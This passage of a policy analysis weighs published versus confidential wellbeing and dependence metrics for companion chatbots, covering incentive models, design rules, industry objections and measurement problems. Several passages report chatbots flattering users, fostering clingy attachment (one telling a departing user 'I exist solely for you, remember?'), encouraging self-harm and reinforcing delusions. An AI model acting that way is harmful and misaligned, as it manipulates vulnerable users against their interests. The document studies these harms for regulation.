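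Regularly published figures help only if companies calculate them the same way each time. When a company replaces its classifier, the rules could require it to run both versions once on the same conversations and publish both results.

### What gets measured gets the effort

Another argument is that companies neglect wellbeing because they measure and reward engagement. Iyer saw something like this at Facebook, where he helped produce dozens of internal reports on the news feed and found that optimising for engagement often exposed people to more harassment and graphic content. Facebook kept optimising for engagement, in part to compete with TikTok.

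*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem mathematically. An employer hires a worker to do several tasks, but can reward only what it can measure. The worker has limited time and attention, so putting more effort into one task makes effort on the others harder. The paper's main example is teachers. If their pay depends on test scores, they may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

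In the most extreme version of the model, effort on one task is a perfect substitute for effort on another, and the employer can measure only one of the two tasks. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all of the worker's effort to it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best by offering a fixed wage. This works because the model assumes people will willingly do some work without a bonus.

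At a chatbot company, the investors are like the employer and the product team is like the worker. Suppose the team has 18 weeks to divide between making the chatbot more engaging, improving how it handles crises, and getting it to encourage users to see their friends. This example uses a milder assumption than the starkest version, with diminishing returns to each task. The team chooses the weeks *t* to maximise:

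*w*₁√*t*₁ + *w*₂√*t*₂ + *w*₃√*t*₃, where *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ = 18

Each weight *w* measures how strongly the team is motivated to do that task. The best split gives each task weeks in proportion to the square of its weight. Engagement has a weight of 2 because investors watch it. The other tasks have a weight of 1 because the staff care about users anyway. We assume that publishing a metric for one of these other tasks raises its weight to 2.

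| Situation | Weeks on engagement | Weeks on crises | Weeks on friendships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company publishes engagement figures only | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Company also publishes a crisis metric | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Company also publishes crisis and friendship metrics | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| No wellbeing metrics, but the weight on engagement falls to 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Publishing the crisis metric raises the total time the team spends on wellbeing from six weeks to ten, but reduces the time it spends on friendships. California's count of crisis referrals, on its own, could similarly draw effort away from unmeasured problems. This is a reason to require dependence indicators as well as crisis figures, as the People-First bill does.

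The last row of the table reaches the best split without measuring wellbeing, which is awkward for supporters of a mandate. Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that an employer can encourage a task by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. They also note that organisations often restrict what people may do when performance is hard to measure. If regulators can't measure dependence well, the model supports restricting the most engaging features instead. The People-First bill does this for minors, but for adults it relies more on published figures and company liability for injuries.

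The tasks may also compete less than the example assumes. In the model, when work on one task makes another easier, rewarding the measured task can help the unmeasured one. A chatbot that lets users leave without making them feel guilty could help them sleep and give them more time for friends.

The result in this example depends on publication raising the crisis metric's weight from 1 to 2. If parents, investors and regulators ignore the metric, its weight stays at 1 and the team still spends 12 weeks on engagement.

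### Evidence for other rules

Supporters also say lawmakers need the figures to write better rules. JCOTS found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but it recommended legislation anyway, partly to collect that evidence. It argues that social media regulation came late because the public lacked data. Much of what people learned about the platforms' safety came from whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits, including one in which New Mexico won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public.

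Oduro recommends that companies document changes to their models and report high-risk events in a standard format, including cases where a chatbot reinforces a delusion. Researchers could compare the two records. If signs of dependence rose among one company's users just after it gave its chatbot a warmer personality, and stayed flat among its rivals' users, the new personality would be a plausible cause. Lawmakers could then consider restricting that feature.

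Quarterly averages could hide such an effect. If an update doubled the rate of dependence for one week before the company withdrew it, the average for the quarter would rise by only about 8%. Companies could instead publish weekly figures once a quarter.

The same data could show whether existing laws work. Eric Lin, a psychiatrist who testified for Washington's chatbot bill, told Rodrigo that the law offers a chance to learn whether measures such as AI disclosures are effective. But he wished the big companies would share more data to better inform decisions.

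Researchers need data for this, but it doesn't necessarily have to be public. Oduro would have companies report to attorneys general or other agencies. Virginia's HB 635, a 2026 bill, would have made companies publish quarterly metrics, such as how often they redirected users to mental health support. JCOTS instead suggests that companies file risk assessments and incident reports with state health agencies, and that it review the quality of the data after a year. Researchers at Stanford want companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. Such records would be far more useful for research than a published percentage.

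The best reason to publish may be that state agencies lack the staff to use the data. JCOTS acknowledges that Virginia has no oversight agency with the technical expertise to implement an AI law effectively, and that attorneys general are often short of resources. Their offices might never read a confidential report, but any academic, journalist or rival company could examine a published one. However, under the People-First bill, the same overstretched attorneys general would have to work out how to measure emotional dependence before companies could publish anything.

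## The case for confidential reports, direct design rules or no mandate

Critics of public reporting disagree about what to do instead. Some want companies to report confidentially to regulators or researchers. Others want to regulate the chatbots directly, and industry groups mostly want fewer detailed duties of any kind.

### Confidential reports

A regulator who receives data in confidence can ask for more than percentages, including conversations that the company could never publish. If a chatbot's crisis referrals doubled, an official with access to the company's records could run last year's classifier on this year's conversations, or have clinicians read a sample, to find out why.

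Supporters also expect companies to be franker in private. In June, CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, wrote to state senators on behalf of a coalition of business groups. It said that companies keep internal risk assessments confidential, and that requiring them to publish these would discourage candour because the assessments could become "fodder for litigation". For example, an engineer might suspect that a new voice feature makes lonely users more attached. The engineer can safely write that down if only colleagues and a regulator will read the assessment, but may prefer to raise it only in conversation if a plaintiff's lawyer might read it too.

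Confidentiality only partly addresses companies' fear that their assessments will be used against them in court, because a court can order a company to hand over unpublished documents. To remove that fear entirely, legislators would have to stop injured users from relying on the assessments in court, which would be much harder to defend than confidentiality.

A confidential system can still involve outsiders. The June 2026 version of AB 2023, a California bill then nearly identical to SB 1119, would have let the Attorney General share companies' audit reports with prosecutors and, under confidentiality agreements, with qualified researchers studying child safety, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026). That version also included a yearly public report with a short summary of each audit, a provision later removed from SB 1119.

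CalChamber objected to most of the outside access. It complained that the definition of a qualified researcher was broad enough to let in people working for a competitor. This criticism is reasonable, but stricter vetting could fix the problem, and the EU already vets researchers who want data from large platforms.

CalChamber also opposed publishing a summary for each company and suggested reporting trends across the industry instead. Industry-wide averages would reveal little about smaller companies. Suppose 0.1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and 2% of a companion chatbot's 20 million users show signs of dependence. The combined rate is about 0.13%. If the companion chatbot's rate doubled to 4%, the combined rate would rise only to about 0.16%.

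CalChamber would also limit compulsory audits to cases with credible evidence of significant risk or repeated violations. This would save money, but the Attorney General would need evidence of a problem before getting the records most likely to reveal one. SB 1119's final text has a similar weakness because it lets the Attorney General get a full audit report only for cause.

The main objection to confidential reporting is that it removes public pressure and can hide weak enforcement, since outsiders wouldn't know if an understaffed office left the reports unread. JCOTS wants legislation to close the information gap with the public as well as with researchers. AB 2023's yearly public report would have partly met this objection, because the Attorney General's office would have had to read the audits to summarise them. Without such a report, the case for confidentiality depends on trusting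 the regulator.

### Rules on the product itself

Governments could also tell companies how to build chatbots, or make them prove their chatbots are safe. *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief (Bernstein, 2026), proposes regulating companion chatbots roughly as the US regulates drugs, medical devices and cars.

Bernstein describes three layers of harm. First, some chatbots lack guardrails and encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations with children. Second, many use human-like personas and flattery to keep people attached. One told a user who was trying to leave, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Third, users lose human relationships and the skills those relationships require. Children learn from arguments and embarrassment with their peers, which they don't experience with an endlessly agreeable companion. Bernstein finds that most legislation deals only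 with guardrails.

Under this framework, a company launching a companion chatbot would first have to show that the chatbot stays within guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. Regulators could order recalls of chatbots already in use. Carmakers carry out some recalls by updating software remotely, and a chatbot company could disable a harmful feature the same way.

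Bernstein expects regulators to use this power rarely. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, because companies know the regulator could force one. A refusal wouldn't have to be final. More than a third of US drug applications first receive a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval. Bernstein therefore argues that proposed bans on companion chatbots for children work like recalls, since a company could return with a safer design. If a foreign company ignored the rules, Apple and Google could remove its app from their US stores.

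The best argument for direct design rules is that they apply to every company, which removes the competitive advantage of a clingy chatbot. Without such rules, a company that makes its chatbot less clingy may lose users to a rival that doesn't. Publishing a dependence indicator helps only if enough users, parents or investors punish a company for a bad score, and the most attached users may be the least likely to leave.

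Some product rules also need no data about users. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants federal standards bodies to develop national benchmarks for children's safety and use them to evaluate the chatbots that children use most. It has also proposed that chatbots used by minors have no persona by default, which a tester could check in an afternoon.

Proving that a chatbot doesn't displace human relationships would be much harder. A company would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who didn't have the chatbot. A trial long enough to show whether teenagers drift away from their friends might take a year, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Pre-market approval would therefore require much the same measurements as a dependence indicator, but before launch.

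Bernstein's framework also relies on reporting, since it would require companies to tell an enforcement authority about adverse effects and changes in use, such as how many hours people spend with a companion. Bernstein argues that this would not be burdensome because companies already collect such data for advertising and training. That is convincing for hours of use, but not for loneliness or lost friendships, which companies would have to ask users about.

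Product rules can also hurt people who benefit from the products. Bernstein cites a 2024 study by Maples and colleagues in which 3% of participants reported that Replika, a companion chatbot, had halted their suicidal thoughts. The figure is self-reported, but a regulator considering a recall would have to take it seriously. Bernstein also notes that adults in relationships with AI companions became very distressed when companies changed the bots' personalities, and sees this as a reason to act before more people become attached.

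### Does mandated disclosure fail?

Supporters of product rules can also cite *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010), a well-known critique of disclosure laws. The paper reviewed research on loan terms, informed consent in medicine, standard contracts and other fields, and concluded that disclosure laws regularly fail to improve people's decisions.

Their explanation is that too many steps have to go right, which is also the weakness of the action cycle. Many people lack the time or the skill with numbers to use the information they are given, and even a clear disclosure competes with all the others for attention. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) gives the example of a mortgage form that a US agency carefully simplified. The form scored well in tests, but real borrowers receive it in a stack of at least 50 forms.

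Any plan that relies on parents comparing dependence indicators in an app store has a serious problem, because the parents most likely to read the figures are probably those who already supervise their children's phones. Ben-Shahar and Schneider find in other settings that disclosure helps educated and well-off people most, while everyone pays for it through higher prices.

The argument is much weaker against figures meant for regulators. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say they are criticizing the standard disclosures that lawmakers think people need in order to choose wisely. A regulator's analyst is paid to read reports, can question the company, and makes similar decisions repeatedly. In *TMI?*, a review of their later book, Bubb (2015) likewise finds that their main critique applies to disclosures meant to improve careful decisions, not those that try to influence people in other ways. Bubb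 recommends testing which disclosures work instead of presuming that they fail.

The case against mandatory disclosure is harder to make for reports to investors. Ben-Shahar's book criticizes the Securities Act of 1933 and later financial laws, but its most detailed evidence concerns borrowers, patients and consumers. In *Defending Disclosure*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Eric Orts replies that certified company accounts probably reduce fraud. Orts also defends greenhouse gas reporting, partly because having to produce a figure can prompt a company to review its own conduct. The essay relies more on examples than on measured effects, so it shows that the book's claim is too broad but not that reporting to investors works.

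Ben-Shahar also argues that expert intermediaries, who digest complex information and give advice, don't need mandated disclosure. This holds for restaurant critics, who can try the food themselves, but an expert can't count users in crisis without the company's data.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that simple information can work, citing Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grades. They add that if the grades push restaurants to improve, customers can benefit without looking at the grades. Supporters of wellbeing metrics similarly need companies to respond to the figures, which matters more than how many users read them.

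Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that lawmakers who pass a disclosure mandate may consider the job done and avoid harder but more effective rules. This risk exists whoever receives the figures, and California offers some evidence for it. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in other listed conduct. In his veto message, he cited SB 243, including its reporting duty, as a law he had recently signed to address the problem. But his main objection was that AB 1064 might amount to a total ban for minors. The legislature passed design rules for children the next year in SB 1119, so SB 243 at most made the delay easier to justify.

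### Industry's objections

Industry groups object first to which products the laws cover. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) warned that SB 243 could impose audits and detailed reporting on AI tools for tutoring, mock interviews or customer service. Legislators later added exemptions and dropped the audits, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*. TechNet, a network of technology executives, still objected that the law covered general-purpose models. This objection matters less for wellbeing metrics than for other duties, because many people use general-purpose assistants for emotional support, including ChatGPT, the subject of OpenAI's estimates of users in distress.

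Cost is another objection. TechNet called SB 243's yearly reports too costly, according to StateScoop. This claim is hard to believe for a count of messages sent by the company's own software, but more plausible for surveys and audits. American Innovators Network argued that SB 1119 would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

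Ben-Shahar and Schneider explain that disclosure mandates hurt small companies more because much of the cost is fixed, and large companies can spread it over more customers. If a survey and an audit cost $400,000 a year, that would be $20 per user for a companion chatbot with 20,000 users, but a thirtieth of a cent per user for ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users. Much of a survey's cost is fixed because a company needs about as many respondents to estimate a rate among 20,000 users as among a billion.

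Small companies' figures would also be less reliable. If 0.15% of 20,000 weekly users show signs of heightened attachment, that is 30 people. By chance, the number could easily be 20 one week and 40 another. Two identical chatbots could publish rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, and a newspaper could report that one was twice as dangerous. Exempting small companies, as New York City did when it limited calorie labels to chains of at least 15 restaurants, would solve both problems. But an exemption based on size would leave out many apps that offer only companionship.

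Industry groups also complain about differing state rules. Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. A company might have to calculate the same rate differently for different states, and the public would get figures that don't match. This is a good reason for a single federal standard, but it doesn't show that there should be no standard.

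Technology companies are also seeking rules that exempt some of their key products, according to McQue (2026), *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined a group of similar state bills, which typically require companies to report crisis referrals. All but one exempt chatbots that are part of another service, which could excuse Meta and Google. A startup with a stand-alone companion app would then have to report while some of the world's largest companies would not, although a concern for small firms would favor exempting the startup instead.

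The most substantial objection is that the measures are immature. CalChamber argued that no objective benchmark separates "severe" emotional harm from the disappointment, anxiety or loneliness many children feel anyway. Auditors could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. CalChamber was writing about a bill that made companies liable for such harm, where a vague definition can be very expensive. A wellbeing metric doesn't need that definition, because a company can report how many teenagers say they feel lonelier without deciding whether the loneliness is severe or whether the chatbot caused it.

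Still, if a poor metric is chosen too early, a regulator may keep it because it is familiar. Once companies have published a figure for three years, changing its definition breaks the comparison with earlier years. TechNet (2026) urged legislators to let SB 243 take effect before expanding it. But the first reports are due in July 2027, so waiting for them would delay a better metric until 2028 or later. The reports also wouldn't reveal much about the referral count's biggest flaws, which are already clear from the law's text.

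### ITIF's mixed position

Ambrose wrote the report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes many chatbot rules but supports some transparency. Ambrose speaks well of SB 243's crisis referrals and its yearly reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention, and considers similar measures in other states useful precautions, despite other flaws in the bills. Ambrose also wants the industry to agree on shared standards, including for "emotional dependency disclosures". The report does not define this phrase, which could mean either a notice warning users about attachment or a published indicator of dependence. Only the indicator would measure how common dependence is.

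ITIF opposes bans for minors, government time limits, universal age checks, mandatory warning labels and rules against sycophancy. It would rather have parents choose the limits, because a feature that harms one child may help another. But it praises one product rule, a Utah law that requires companies to test that a mental health chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human therapist.

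Ambrose opposes warning labels, arguing that most users ignore them, which is the same problem Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe. That problem doesn't apply to reports sent to a state office, so ITIF can consistently support such reports and oppose warning labels.

Ambrose also rejects the word "addiction" for chatbot use, saying that current research doesn't support it. A dependence indicator could avoid the word and record how many users say they have lost sleep or stopped seeing friends. A low figure would strengthen ITIF's case.

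The disagreement over sycophancy shows why such figures would be useful. Ambrose cites a *Science* study that found users prefer sycophantic models even when they give bad advice, and concludes that people enjoy affirming language as long as the system is safe. Bernstein cites *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng and colleagues, which is probably the same study, as evidence of harm. People can prefer something that leaves them worse off, and an engagement figure would record only the preference.

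### What would change people's minds

Supporters of published figures, confidential reports, product rules and no detailed mandate disagree partly about facts. The table shows how the answers to four questions should change their views.

| Question | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can companies measure wellbeing and dependence well enough to compare chatbots? | Industry groups lose their objection that the measures are immature. | Supporters of published figures should favour limits on specific features, which testers can check without user data. |
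| Do companies change their conduct when figures become public? | Supporters of confidential reports must show that franker reporting is worth the lost pressure. | Supporters of published figures should settle for confidential reports or product rules. |
| Can companies easily improve the figures without helping users? | Supporters of published figures should insist on audits and on regulators' access to raw data, or turn to product rules. | Supporters of confidential reports lose one reason to distrust a simple published rate. |
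| Will courts let governments require publication? | Industry groups lose their free-speech objection and have to rely on cost and accuracy. | Supporters of published figures should look to confidential reports, which may be easier to defend. |

A prevalence figure wouldn't change the minds of some people, such as those who think that no company should sell artificial friends to children and those who think that only parents should decide.

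Product rules also face legal doubts. Bernstein expects courts to treat features such as flattery as part of how a product works rather than as protected speech, but Ambrose expects companies to challenge time limits under the First Amendment. Bernstein's plan also depends on measurement. If nobody can measure whether a chatbot displaces human relationships, no company can prove that its chatbot doesn't, and regulators would have to either approve companion chatbots without that proof or keep them all off the market.

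## Whether wellbeing and dependence can be measured well enough to publish

The best-known wellbeing metrics for a chatbot come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI published estimates of weekly users in distress, along with the share of messages that contained possible signs of each problem.

| Problem | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
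| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15%, counting explicit signs of planning or intent | 0.05%, counting explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. Someone who writes that they hope not to wake up tomorrow might count towards the share of messages but not the share of users, because they haven't mentioned a plan. The share of users with any suicidal thoughts is therefore probably higher than 0.15%. Readers also can't add the three user figures, because some people show signs of more than one problem. The share of users with at least one problem could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%.

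A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people have a problem over a year. If the same users show heightened attachment every week, the yearly figure is also 0.15%, but if entirely different users do so each week, it is 7.8% (52 × 0.15%). A regulator would want to respond differently to a small group with lasting problems than to a common experience that passes.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, had outside experts review the definitions, and used an automated system to flag conversations. The company treats emotional reliance as concerning when a user seems exclusively attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

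OpenAI warned that the estimates could "change materially" as its methods and user base changed, and that small differences in measurement greatly affect numbers this low. It gave no margin of error and didn't say what share of the flagged users really had the problem. It appears not to have updated the estimates in the thirteen months since. Applying the old 0.15% to today's 1.2 billion weekly users gives 1.8 million people with heightened attachment, but outsiders can't tell whether the rate still holds.

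### Test scores and figures on real users

OpenAI publishes newer numbers on emotional reliance, but they measure the model's replies rather than its users' reliance. They appear in system cards, the documents AI companies release with a new model to describe how they tested it. OpenAI collects difficult conversations, has the model reply, and grades the replies. In October 2025 its new model scored 97% on emotional reliance. That doesn't mean 3% of users are dependent, or even that 3% of ordinary replies are bad, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong.

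OpenAI measured that month's update in three ways. The table shows the drop in undesirable replies under each method. The first column is calculated from the test scores.

| Problem | Automated tests, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Real conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with the older GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 65% | 39% |
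| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

Some of the gap exists because the clinicians used a different model for comparison. Still, a company advertising its progress on emotional reliance could accurately report either 94% or 42%.

The clinicians also disagreed with each other, with any two reaching the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were good, two clinicians would agree 50% of the time by chance, so their actual agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. More computing power won't fix this, because an automated grader needs human judgements to copy.

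Test scores and real-world results can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking handled emotional reliance slightly worse than its predecessor in tests. When OpenAI gave the two models to different groups of real users, the new one did better, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result.

Most of the other live results were too imprecise to be conclusive, which is normal when measuring rare problems. Suppose 0.15% of users normally receive a bad reply and a new model raises this by a tenth, to 0.165%. A company would need about 1.1 million users on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. OpenAI can run an experiment that large, but most companion chatbot companies can't.

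More recent cards still rely on tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes emotional reliance among six categories of tests for users under 18. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. OpenAI cautions against treating the results as estimates of how often problems occur in normal use. It also says that scores from different cards generally aren't comparable because the tests and grading change, so a parent couldn't compare two years of cards to see whether ChatGPT had become less likely to encourage emotional reliance.

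Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, has sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating, but none on emotional reliance. Anthropic has separately described its work on users' wellbeing, which focuses on suicide and self-harm and on sycophancy.

The suicide results in Anthropic's card depend heavily on what the company tests. In long simulated conversations, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time (±14 percentage points) on its own and 94% of the time (±7) on Anthropic's website, where the company adds standing instructions. Other companies build apps on the same model and write their own instructions. A mandate would therefore need to require a score for each app, because the underlying model's score could be far too low or too high.

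### Why rare problems are hard to count

Counting real users brings a different difficulty. When a problem is rare, even a very accurate classifier makes many of its mistakes on people who don't have it, because there are so many more of them. The published rate depends on the classifier's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of everyone else it correctly leaves unflagged:

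measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are in crisis. The figures in this example are illustrative, not OpenAI's. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 1,200 of the users in crisis and about 1,000 of the 998,500 others. The company would report that 0.22% of its users are in crisis, but only about 55% of the users it counted would be.

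If the engineers then improve the specificity to 99.95%, false alarms drop to about 500. The published rate falls by over a fifth, to 0.17%, even though nothing about the users has changed.

| What happened | True rate | Specificity | Published rate | Share of flagged users in crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.15% | 99.9% | 0.22% | 55% |
| The classifier improved | 0.15% | 99.95% | 0.17% | 71% |
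| Crises halved | 0.075% | 99.9% | 0.16% | 38% |
| Crises doubled | 0.30% | 99.9% | 0.34% | 71% |

A better classifier would produce a published rate of 0.17%, and half as many crises would produce 0.16%, so someone who saw only the published rates could hardly tell the two apart. Because the number of false alarms barely changes, the published rate also falls by only 27% when crises halve and rises by only 55% when they double. These problems can arise even if nobody adjusts the classifier to make the company look good.

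OpenAI compares its system to a test for a rare disease in a footnote, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of true cases.

In principle, a company could correct for the errors by rearranging the formula:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This works only if the company knows the specificity almost exactly. If the measured rate is 0.22% and the sensitivity is 80%, a specificity of 99.95% gives a true rate of 0.21%, while 99.85% gives 0.09%. Reviewers would have to check about 380,000 users who aren't in crisis to estimate the specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

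A cheaper method is to have clinicians read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users and report how many were in crisis. This would estimate the share of flagged users in crisis to within about three percentage points. Multiplying that share by the published rate gives the percentage of users who were both flagged and in crisis. In the example, this is 0.12% both before and after the improvement (0.22% × 55% and 0.17% × 71%), so the false fall disappears. Colorado's draft rules would allow a similar calculation for crisis referrals.

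The corrected figure would still change if the classifier began catching more of the true cases. To check for this, the company could keep a set of a few hundred conversations that clinicians had agreed were crises and run every new classifier on them. With 400 such conversations, it could estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within about four percentage points. The company would need to add to the set regularly, since the way people write about suicide changes.

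These checks seem good enough to make a published rate of suicidal planning useful. They work less well for emotional attachment, because chat logs rarely show whether a chatbot has replaced other people in a user's life.

### Anthropic's counts of conversations

Anthropic has tried to measure attachment and reliance in more detail. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. They mainly looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. They also rated users' emotional attachment, reliance and vulnerability as none, mild, moderate or severe.

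Moderate attachment includes a user telling Claude that it understands them better than anyone. Attachment is severe when the user's identity has become bound up with Claude, as in "I don't know who I am without you". Reliance has a separate scale, on which severe means the user can't get through the day without Claude. Separating the two makes sense because a programmer might panic during an outage without feeling any affection for the software.

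Each type of severe rating on these scales occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, occurred in about one in 300. That rate isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning, because Anthropic counted conversations rather than users and its category covers far more than suicide. A journalist who overlooked these differences might conclude that Claude's users are twice as troubled as ChatGPT's.

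The rates also depend on what people use a chatbot for. Moderate or severe risk of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If a chatbot has 100 conversations about relationships with a rate of 8%, and 900 others with a rate of 1%, its overall rate is 1.7%. If programmers then add 1,000 conversations with a rate of 0.5%, the overall rate drops to 1.1%, even though the rate for relationship conversations is still 8%. Publishing the rate for each topic would avoid this problem.

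Sharma and colleagues checked the classifier against human ratings and found that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a moderate case rated severe still passes. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, rating 5% of them as severe would inflate the severe count by half.

For privacy reasons, the researchers also looked at each conversation separately. Someone who opens thirty short chats a day to ask what to eat, what to wear and whether to text back might not seem dependent in any of them. A company could find this pattern by linking a user's conversations, but it would have to build a much more intimate file on each person.

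Conversations seldom show what happened afterwards. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and in 0.018% they found signs that users had acted against their values. They consider these figures minimums, since someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may never come back to say so.

In a 2025 study, McCain and other Anthropic researchers classified 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional, including requests for personal advice and companionship. This helps show how common such use is, but not how users are doing, since someone might seek advice because they are doing badly or because they are sensibly planning a difficult conversation with their boss.

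### Whether the chatbot caused the problem

Even a perfect count of users in crisis wouldn't show whether the chatbot had harmed them. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, according to the National Alliance on Mental Illness, and that many of them must use ChatGPT. Readers can't use that figure to judge whether OpenAI's 0.15% is high or low, because the American figure counts anyone who had such thoughts over a year, while OpenAI's counts only people who typed explicit signs of planning or intent in one week.

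Distressed people also seek out chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. Among those in severe distress, almost half had.

If distressed people are more likely to use AI for support, that alone could make a chatbot look harmful. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 adults who use AI are severely distressed. If half of those 500 use AI for support, and a third of all 10,000 do, then about 7.5% of the people who use it for support are severely distressed, compared with about 3.7% of everyone else. People who use AI for support would be twice as likely to be severely distressed, even if it had no effect on anyone.

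Researchers can deal with this by randomly assigning people to use chatbots in different ways. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did so in a trial that accompanied OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to have personal conversations, non-personal conversations or conversations of their choice, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

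People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less at the end of the study. But the researchers hadn't randomised how much people used it, so lonely people may have chatted more. They did randomise whether people used voice or text and what kind of conversations they had, and those results were more mixed. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce dependence.

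That last result is a problem for a mandate with only one metric, because a company required to report dependence would have a reason to encourage personal conversations, while one required to report loneliness would have a reason to discourage them. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether people would have been better off not using one.

A smaller trial, described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did have such a comparison. Researchers assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days, and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But with so few people, a simple comparison could reliably detect only an effect of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, which would be large for three weeks of chatting.

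Longer studies have mostly been observational. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so at the end as well, and more intensive use at the end was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this association.

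This fits the worry that companions displace friends, but the researchers measured chatbot use, time with people and final wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so the data can't show which came first. Someone whose friends had moved away that spring might be unhappy and chat more as a result. Once the researchers accounted for later use, intensive use at the start didn't directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. The results might also have been different if the 63% of original participants who didn't return had done so.

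The most informative trial so far is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which blocked more than thirty AI assistants for 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group lost access for two weeks and the other for a single day. Loneliness fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, which would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to the 46th.

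The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt more supported, but their mood and broader wellbeing didn't change significantly. Two weeks after the trial, they were still less lonely. They knew they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers. Everyone who joined was also willing to give it up for $40 a week. People who felt they couldn't cope without a chatbot would probably have refused, so we may learn little from the trial about the users who most worry regulators.

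About 84% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that when they went without AI, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. If replacing those requests is how AI made people lonelier, a classifier that searched their chats for emotional attachment would have found almost nothing. A company could therefore report low dependence while its product slightly reduced how often millions of people talked to each other.

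Time spent would also have been a poor measure, because people who used AI for longer each day didn't benefit more from the break. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more.

### Dependence scales and user surveys

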